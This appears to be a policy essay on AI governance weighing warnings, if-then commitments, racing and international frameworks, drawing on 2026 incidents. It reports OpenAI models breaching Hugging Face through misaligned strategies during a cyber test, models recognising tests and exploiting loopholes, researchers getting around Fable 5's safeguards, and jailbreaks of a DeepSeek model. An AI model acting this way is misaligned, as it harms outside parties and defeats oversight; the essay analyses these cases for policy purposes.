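Suppose that the damage AI could do doubles every four months, and that a government needs 24 months to turn an incident into a working rule. The danger doubles six times while officials write the rule, so by the time it takes effect, the danger is 2⁶, or 64, times as large as the one that prompted it. The doubling time is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

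| Doubling time | Rule takes 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |

Nobody has measured how fast potential damage grows, but researchers have measured capability. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If potential damage also tripled every year, it would grow ninefold in two years. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But an AI that can complete tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as dangerous, since damage also depends on who uses it and how well the targets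 defend themselves.

A government can narrow the gap by making rules faster. Amodei's pacing plan would instead narrow it by lengthening the doubling time. Acting early does not solve the problem by itself, because a law that names particular tests or a particular amount of computing power may soon cover the wrong systems. This favors giving a competent agency the power to update its requirements over writing every requirement into law.

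### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong danger. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would hide criminals from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue that governments should need stronger reasons to restrict a technology when they have only predicted its harms.

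Companies can make the same mistake. Anthropic's early safety policy led it to focus on preventing model weight theft, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky worries that this focus may have led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

Even restrictions aimed at the right danger have drawbacks. They keep useful tools from people who would never misuse them, and large companies can afford licenses and lawyers more easily than new ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They argue that trying to limit powerful AI to a few owners would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. Concentration may have a benefit they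 don't count, since firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take less risk when they have fewer competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They want governments to hire more technical experts, set up early-warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defend hospitals and power grids. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. Automated tools that find software flaws are one precedent. They have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions cause harm. Attackers had the upper hand for a time when computer worms first spread across the internet,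 and Narayanan and Kapoor think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose early restrictions and favor early preparation. The hard disagreement is about the most extreme risks, because a resilient society can recover from a cyberattack but not from a permanent loss of control. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero, and they expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor roles long before anyone gives it an important one. They also acknowledge that some measures they favor, such as releasing model weights openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if their forecast is wrong.

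Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no recommendation, but a simple calculation shows how heavily a government that waits depends on getting a warning.

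### How reliable must a warning be?

Suppose that a danger is real with probability 0.1 and would then cost 50 unless someone prevents it. Prevention costs 1, whether a government pays for it now or after a warning. A government that acts now pays 1 for certain. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, a usable warning comes in time with probability *q*, and the government then pays 1. Otherwise, it loses 50. The expected cost of waiting is

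0.1 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 50] = 5 − 4.9*q*.

This is less than 1 only if *q* is above 4/4.9, or about 0.82. So waiting is the better choice only if a usable warning would arrive more than four times in five, even though the danger is probably not real.

The threshold moves when one of the other numbers changes:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
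| The disaster costs 500 | 0.98 |
| The danger is real with probability 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Acting early costs 3 | 0.41 |
| Early action works only half the time | 0.31 |
| Acting after the warning costs 10 | Never |

The "never" reflects Collingridge's point about late control, because if the technology has spread so far that the burden of controlling it is 10, even a perfect warning doesn't make waiting the better choice. The arguments for waiting also have large effects. If an early rule sacrifices more benefits than expected, or has an even chance of targeting the wrong danger, a much less reliable warning is enough to justify waiting.

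Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, waiting is always better if the probability that the danger is real is below 0.02, so a disagreement of that size can reverse the answer. The calculation is still useful because it separates the question of how likely a catastrophe is from the question of whether a warning would work, and people who will never agree on the first can still investigate the second.

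A warning is usable only if someone notices it, someone understands it, the news reaches people with the power to act, and they act in time. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, all four succeed only 81 percent of the time, just short of what the example requires. Bengio and colleagues report that noticing is getting harder because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A race makes timely action less likely, because faster development leaves less time between the warning and the disaster.

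False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. If a third of the dangers that turn out not to be real also produce a warning, the government sometimes pays for prevention it does not need, and the threshold rises to 0.88. Monitoring, incident reporting and legal powers to intervene make a warning more likely to be usable, but they have to exist before the warning arrives, so a government that seriously intends to wait has to spend money on preparation.

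### Deciding the response in advance

Agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives can shorten the time between warning and action. Karnofsky explains this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay any model that has a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place.

In Karnofsky's main example, the commitment takes effect when a model can give advice good enough for a malicious person to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model could offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

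People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain a particular capability can still agree to add safeguards if it does. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive is agreeing to little more than testing. Governments could make similar commitments. Transformer describes AI researchers' proposal for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses.

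The hardest part is recognizing when the condition has been met. The ideal test of Karnofsky's example would have novices try to build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier tasks instead. If a model passes them, the real danger is still uncertain, as Anthropic later found when it tested for biological weapons risk. Karnofsky therefore suggests adding a buffer by starting safeguards when the capability seems near. By 2026 he was less optimistic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he calls this uncertainty a "grey zone", and Anthropic had been in it for more than nine months. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince governments.

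People may also get used to evidence that arrives gradually. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a 2020 commitment to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. AI has since met that condition, but development did not pause. Nobody had made such a commitment, and its wording is so loose that a harmless laboratory demonstration would trigger it. But the example shows why it helps to write down a precise condition before anyone has a reason to dispute it.

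In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which it had not yet had to keep. Six months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision and slowed down.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a model uses and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior.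 On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra is the best evidence so far that an if-then commitment can change what a company does. OpenAI acted before it was sure of the danger, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The delay was temporary, and a later version of Astra was on the market by December. OpenAI also had other reasons to look careful, since its models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, although it told reporters that the new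 safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that event. While applying the framework, OpenAI was also rewriting it, saying that a document mostly from 2023 no longer fit its systems. A company that writes, interprets and revises its own commitment can loosen it at any of those stages.

### A warning in July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a security breach in mid-July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The case for waiting depends on warnings like this one, which was serious and public but far short of a catastrophe.

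The warning was not easy to notice. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model because, according to Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after the behavior was detected (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

OpenAI also misread the event at first. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it initially treated the breach mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The diagnosis matters because tighter security around a test environment doesn't change what a model will do to finish a task.

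Incidents may also go unreported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events and that the European reporting duty has important limits. Two other incidents, one in May and one in June, became known only later. If officials had known about them at the time, the July breach might have been less of a surprise.

OpenAI responded faster than Congress. By August 7, it was running the new monitoring on Astra's tool use. On September 30, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a Senate subcommittee was still discussing what to do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley proposed making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. Fear of losing a race can therefore make a warning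 harder to act on, even when everyone has heard it. Liability would work partly in advance, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to discover bad behavior before a system is given an important role. OpenAI's models misbehaved in a test, and the company changed its practices. But the test harmed an outside company, which weakens the assumption that early failures stay small and contained.

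### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, the US government had reacted much faster to a weaker signal. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government approved the return of Mythos to some American organizations on June 26, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

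Anthropic says the danger was small because less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers while cutting off legitimate users, and it was the kind of false alarm that makes waiting for warnings a worse policy. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion and called the order a misunderstanding, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks were spent making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests.

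Officials acted within three days because they already had the legal power to do so, but they had no agreed way to judge whether the discovery justified using it. Anthropic points out that companies and governments had no common standard for how serious a safeguard failure is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a failure by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. With such a standard, officials could have asked on the first day whether weaker models could do the same thing.

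The suspension also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention. The government acted on a harm that had not happened, placed the burden on the company that made the tool rather than on anyone who had misused it, and relied on executive power. Its order alone cut off Fable's users in every country. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process and rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

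## The argument for a global framework and the objections to it

The US order against Fable 5 applied to a single company. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws, an attacker only needed to switch to another developer's model, perhaps a Chinese one. Supporters of a global safety framework want to close such gaps with shared rules, institutions or limits on AI risk. A framework counts as global if it is open to all countries or includes the leading AI powers.

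### Five premises

The argument for such a framework has five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would cross borders.
2. If one company or country holds back alone, most of the danger remains.
3. A shared rule changes what each competitor gains by racing.
4. The parties can check each other's compliance well enough.
5. The framework's own dangers are smaller than those it removes.

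How far a catastrophe would spread depends on its cause. Air travelers would carry an engineered pathogen across borders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if an AI system disrupted one country's pension payments, neighboring countries would barely be affected. Premise 1 is true only of some harms, which is a reason to limit a global framework to those and leave the rest to national law.

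Premise 2 requires rivals who are close behind and don't slow down. Among companies this looks true, since in Gan's model of three laboratories, one that slows down alone achieves only 27 percent of the possible reduction in risk. Whether the premise holds for a country depends on how far ahead that country is.

Premise 3 holds only if a rule reassures competitors who would hold back if they trusted each other, or penalizes those who would race anyway. The rule also has to limit how fast competitors develop AI, because safety reports alone don't reduce the reward for being first.

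Checking compliance has to be fast more than perfect, because the other parties must catch a cheater before it gains a lead they can't close. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to play no part in a state's economy. That description fits a secret military program better than the companies of 2026, which build their most advanced models in the same kind of data centers that serve their customers.

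Premise 5 requires a comparison with the race. A framework could have serious dangers of its own and still be worth having.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and at least 20,000 Iraqi dead.

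Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and treats it as a reason to get ahead. He argues that a country two years ahead could delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from capability research to alignment, while a country only two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival to do either. The leader in Armstrong's model takes more precautions when it is further ahead, which partly supports him.

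Aschenbrenner also argues that an authoritarian victory could be permanent. Every past dictator depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but robots would obey, and AI could monitor every citizen for signs of dissent. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants the world to keep political systems that can correct their mistakes. His argument therefore doesn't depend on American values being better.

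Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments understand AI well enough to fear it, they will also understand that being a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each will be tempted to break the treaty and will expect the other to break it. He prefers the precedent of nuclear technology, where the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses if they gave up the bomb, and backed the bargain with its military power. He wants international rules too, but he wants the United States to win first and enforce them afterwards.

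Many people in Washington share his priorities. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building general AI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a press account of private conversations with President Biden's top officials. According to that account, they judged every move by whether it kept China from reaching general AI first.

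Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the case. It denies that the competition has a finish line but urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in the policy, but some of its evidence comes from the US government. When government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. If that gap in safety lasts, which country leads will matter to people everywhere.

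### Does a lead buy safety?

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer this case in *Against racing to AGI*. They first accept that general AI may come soon and would let its owner dominate everyone else, then argue that racing is still unwise. Both also co-wrote the "triple risk" paper of October 2026, so the two works are not independent. Its three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

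A lead in the AI race makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Their judgment is harsh, given that the government had just signed the White House Accord, but the accord does not require a leader to slow down.

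If its rival keeps going at full speed, a country that is six months ahead can delay by a total of six months before the rival catches up, whether it stops for six months or works at half speed for a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Chinese developers are only months behind, so the United States would have to race to extend its lead before it could slow down by that much.

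More time for alignment would also leave several dangers unaddressed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: AI that seizes power, people who use obedient AI to seize it, a war to stop a rival's project, a collapse after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Alignment directly addresses only the first. If each had an independent 3 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 11 percent. Governments would have to deal with the rest through laws, institutions and agreements, and they would not have time to develop these during a race.

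Advocates of racing have a good argument that alignment researchers may need highly capable models to study, in which case slower development would also slow safety research. Amodei believes this was true in 2023, when doing alignment research during a pause would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that extra time would now be well spent. People still disagree about how much safety work will depend on the next model, and the answer may vary by problem.

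### Would an authoritarian victory be worse?

Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. But they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in America, and that China might attack before the monopoly was complete. Aschenbrenner's plan increases the danger of an American dictator. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports that he proposed that the US government take over the leading AI laboratories, which would put the technology closer to whoever controls the government.

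Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race would dominate the losers. An AI at capability level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but a rival at level 29 would be far from helpless. Rivals can also close a gap through theft. On a five-level security scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the best-equipped states.

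This answer, like Arbel and Tokson's doubts that the race has a finish line, depends on a disputed forecast about self-improving AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a developer is most likely to lose control of an AI while it is rapidly improving itself, and that no country would win if that happened.

For someone who fears both outcomes, the case for racing depends on how much it changes the chance of each. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 percent and lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory from 30 to 15 percent. Racing is then worthwhile if an authoritarian victory would be more than two thirds as bad as losing control. If racing lowers the chance of that victory only from 30 to 25 percent, the victory would have to be more than twice as bad as losing control. People who consider human extinction the worst possible outcome can therefore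 support racing only if they think it has a large effect on who wins.

### Will rivals race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a game and change its payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows a state's payoff in each situation.

| Assumption added | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
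| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is possible and has its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They warn readers to trust only the order of these numbers. In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the extra danger of a race changes nobody's decision. In the third row, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival still races. Only the last row is a stag hunt, where holding back is better if the rival is more than one third likely to hold back too.

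The conclusion therefore depends on the increase from 3 to 5 for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this increase by the risks that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, would reduce. But cooperation has this value only if states can verify and enforce their agreements, and they concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Their argument against racing thus depends on premise 4.

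They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to, and they worry that racing would persuade China to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses Leopold Aschenbrenner of helping to create the dangerous world he describes. The United States has made this kind of mistake before. It began building an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, but Germany decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942.

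The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in frontier systems and that many leading models had downloadable weights, neither of which they would expect in a real race. By May 2026, Anthropic had noticed that Chinese laboratories were keeping their best models private, and it estimated Beijing's spending on AI and chips at tens of billions of dollars. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, he expected tighter security, but the American government loosened its export controls. His prediction that China would make an all-out effort is also political.

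### National law and a coalition of democracies

A country can adopt some safety rules without waiting for others. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that over four years China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. Many of those rules serve censorship, so they are weak evidence of how much rules to prevent catastrophes would slow innovation, but they show that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete.

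American proposals have been lighter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the most discussed bills, from California and New York, as requiring large companies to disclose information such as the document that specifies how their models should behave. A country that adopts rules like these gives up little. It needs a shared rule only when safety measures slow it enough for a rival to take advantage.

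*America First* asks whether the United States could slow the frontier alone, since it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. The answer depends on how Chinese developers keep up. Suppose America is six months ahead and halves its speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in a year, and the world gains six months. But if China depends on copying American models, it slows down too. At 70 percent of its former speed, it needs 30 months to catch up, and the world gains 15. Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to copying and to loopholes in export controls. That account, if correct, is a reason to think America could slow down for longer without China's consent.

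Amodei's plan starts even smaller, with his own company admitting outside evaluators. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The leading developers are American, so the coalition's foreign members would matter more for their role in making chips than for their AI. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands fill roles in the chip industry that no country can easily replace.

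A coalition could start without waiting for Beijing, and its members already share intelligence and can take disputes to independent courts. But it can slow down only while its lead over China lasts, unless it also slows China. Tighter export controls might do that, but Chinese leaders would have good reason to see them as an attempt to win the race. A coalition that wants China to join later therefore has to say what China would get in return for restraint.

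### A deal between the United States and China

Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to develop frontier AI. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover nearly all the leading developers. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use their September AI dialogue to define the most urgent safety concerns and share research.

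Such a deal could be much narrower than a slowdown. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can cooperate with China on safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. Both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads through shared software and third countries. There is a Cold War precedent. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because each side was safer if the other kept control of its arsenal. Similarly, neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of an AI.

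Narrow cooperation avoids cheating because each side benefits from doing its part. For the same reason, it does little about racing. The two governments could exchange incident reports every week and still train larger models as fast as they can. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests a middle course in which the governments use their dialogue to draft guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Both would remain free to race, but they could reach an agreement more quickly if they later wanted one.

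### Deterrence

States might also restrain each other by threats. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the major powers recognize a situation the three call mutual assured AI malfunction. In this situation, a state would not try to dominate the others through superintelligence because it would expect them to sabotage its project, with military attack as a last resort. Six weeks earlier, according to Transformer, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

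Deterrence doesn't require a treaty or trust, which makes it the most serious alternative to a global framework for people who think rivals will always cheat. It also requires less agreement about AI safety, since a state that dismisses the danger of losing control of AI may still fear domination by a rival.

But a threat deters only a government that believes it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over work that still looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The threat would therefore be most believable when it was most dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects become well protected against covert sabotage, only the threat of military attack remains. A mistaken report of a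 secret project could start a war.

Deterrence, like an agreement, depends on knowing what the rival is building. An agreement can let inspectors look and the accused explain, but under deterrence each side relies on spies, and the accused may not learn of the suspicion until it is attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence might allow more time for cooperation, but could also create so much hostility that cooperation fails.

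### How few parties would be enough?

Two governments might be enough for a temporary slowdown at the frontier, with help from the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines. A lasting limit needs more members because the knowledge spreads and the cost falls. If the computing power needed to match a given model dropped by two thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, which many governments and companies could obtain. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 general-AI projects in 37 countries by 2020, and some of those running them dismissed safety concerns.

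Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, even a treaty signed by every country would be hard to enforce forever. The number of parties a framework needs therefore depends on its purpose. An agreement between two parties could allow a few more years for safety research and stronger defenses, while a permanent ban would need nearly everyone to join and might still fail.

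### Concentrated power

An institution able to stop the world's richest companies from training a model could abuse that power. A government could use safety as a pretext to shut down a company that had offended it, and two governments could use a shared regime to keep everyone else dependent on them.

How serious this danger is depends on what the institution does. A body that inspects data centers and can forbid training runs has no superintelligence of its own. If governments instead gave one international project the sole right to build superintelligence, its managers would hold the power that Aschenbrenner fears a dictator would have, and the founders' good intentions would be weak protection.

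Racing also concentrates power, and Katzke and Futerman's warning of an overthrow at home would apply to whichever country won. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that trying to win would end in catastrophe for Americans even if their superintelligence stayed obedient and in the right hands. On this count, a framework that only sets limits compares well with racing. Its founders could also require several governments to approve any order, allow appeals to a court and make powers expire unless members renew them. These safeguards would make the institution's power harder to abuse, but they would also make it harder for the institution to act within days.

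### Protection for the leading companies

Many critics of the September 2026 calls for a slowdown focused on who was making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", a barrier that protects the leaders from competition.

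Karpf objects more specifically to the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks obey their supervisors because the government can fine them. The evaluators would also work beside Anthropic employees who start at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that if the evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will soon apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company. He expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

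This is a strong case against letting companies design and police their own limits. It also supports a framework with public enforcement, which Karpf favors. Amodei's plan partly includes such enforcement, since it would have governments require outside evaluators at every frontier company. Governments could pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers and bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected.

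Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its form. An expensive license protects them, but a limit on development speed that applies only at the frontier has nearly the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while everyone behind them catches up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that proposes licenses for everyone but no limit on its own speed therefore deserves more suspicion than one that accepts the limit.

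Motives can't settle the dispute, because talk of a race benefits AI companies too. Wang headed a company that sold data to AI developers when he ran his advertisement.

### Lost benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delaying AI would mean that some people die of diseases it could have cured.

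About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, a framework that delays it by one year would result in 15 million additional deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points to save more lives than are lost. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold for a catastrophic risk, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 15 percentage points.

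The case for slowing all AI development depends heavily on dangers to humanity as a whole. For smaller disasters, governments should look for measures that cause less delay, such as restricting access to models that could help make a pathogen. A slowdown also need not affect the systems people already have. Hospitals and laboratories were still learning to use the 2025 models when the 2026 models arrived, and they could keep learning to use existing models while new ones arrived more slowly.

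### Countries left out

If Washington and Beijing write the rules, more than 190 other countries will live under limits they did not choose. Poorer countries could lose the most. Many of their companies and universities can't afford the best commercial models and rely on free ones with downloadable weights, which a strict framework might restrict. The competitors already treat these countries largely as customers. Anthropic's *2028* names global distribution, meaning whose AI the world economy runs on, as one of four fronts on which democracies should beat China.

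These countries have no say in the race either, and would suffer from a catastrophe they did nothing to cause, but this usual reply gives them no reason to help enforce a framework. The nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner admires gave states a reason by promising help with nuclear power to those that gave up the bomb. An AI framework could offer free access to medical and educational systems, a share of computing power, and votes on the rules. It could also exempt models well below the frontier, so that a clinic in Malawi could keep using a free model while the largest developers waited for permission to train the next frontier model. The leading powers would have to pay for much of this, and they will need these countries' cooperation more as the cost of building dangerous systems falls.

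## Proposed designs for international frameworks

Proposals for a global safety framework differ mainly in which part of the race they would change. The mildest would only give competitors better information about each other. Stricter ones would set safety standards for every developer, limit how fast developers may advance, prohibit certain systems, or decide who may build the most advanced AI. A single plan can combine several of these measures, as Amodei's does, but each affects a different incentive. Better information may be enough in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting whatever the others do.

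### What competitors know

A transparency rule lets developers build what they like but requires them to disclose what they are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary version. The company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these figures. An international version would require every frontier developer to report the same figures to evaluators trusted by all member countries.

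Reports of this kind change what each competitor expects of the others. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its computing power from capability research to safety. If its rivals can see the change, they have a better reason to slow down than any promise would give them, because the laboratory has already given up computing power it could have used to compete. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies coordinate on pacing, so others could also use the figures to check whether a slowdown was real.

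However, competitors would all need to measure the share of research that AI performs in the same way. They could use lines of code, hours saved or experiments run, and a company that wanted to look slow could choose whichever measure gave the lowest number.

### Shared standards and the nuclear bargain

A safety standard removes the advantage of skipping a precaution, because every competitor has to take it. Under most proposals, a public agency would enforce the standards. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Amodei has suggested an agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could test frontier models and stop a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a body that reviews models before launch.

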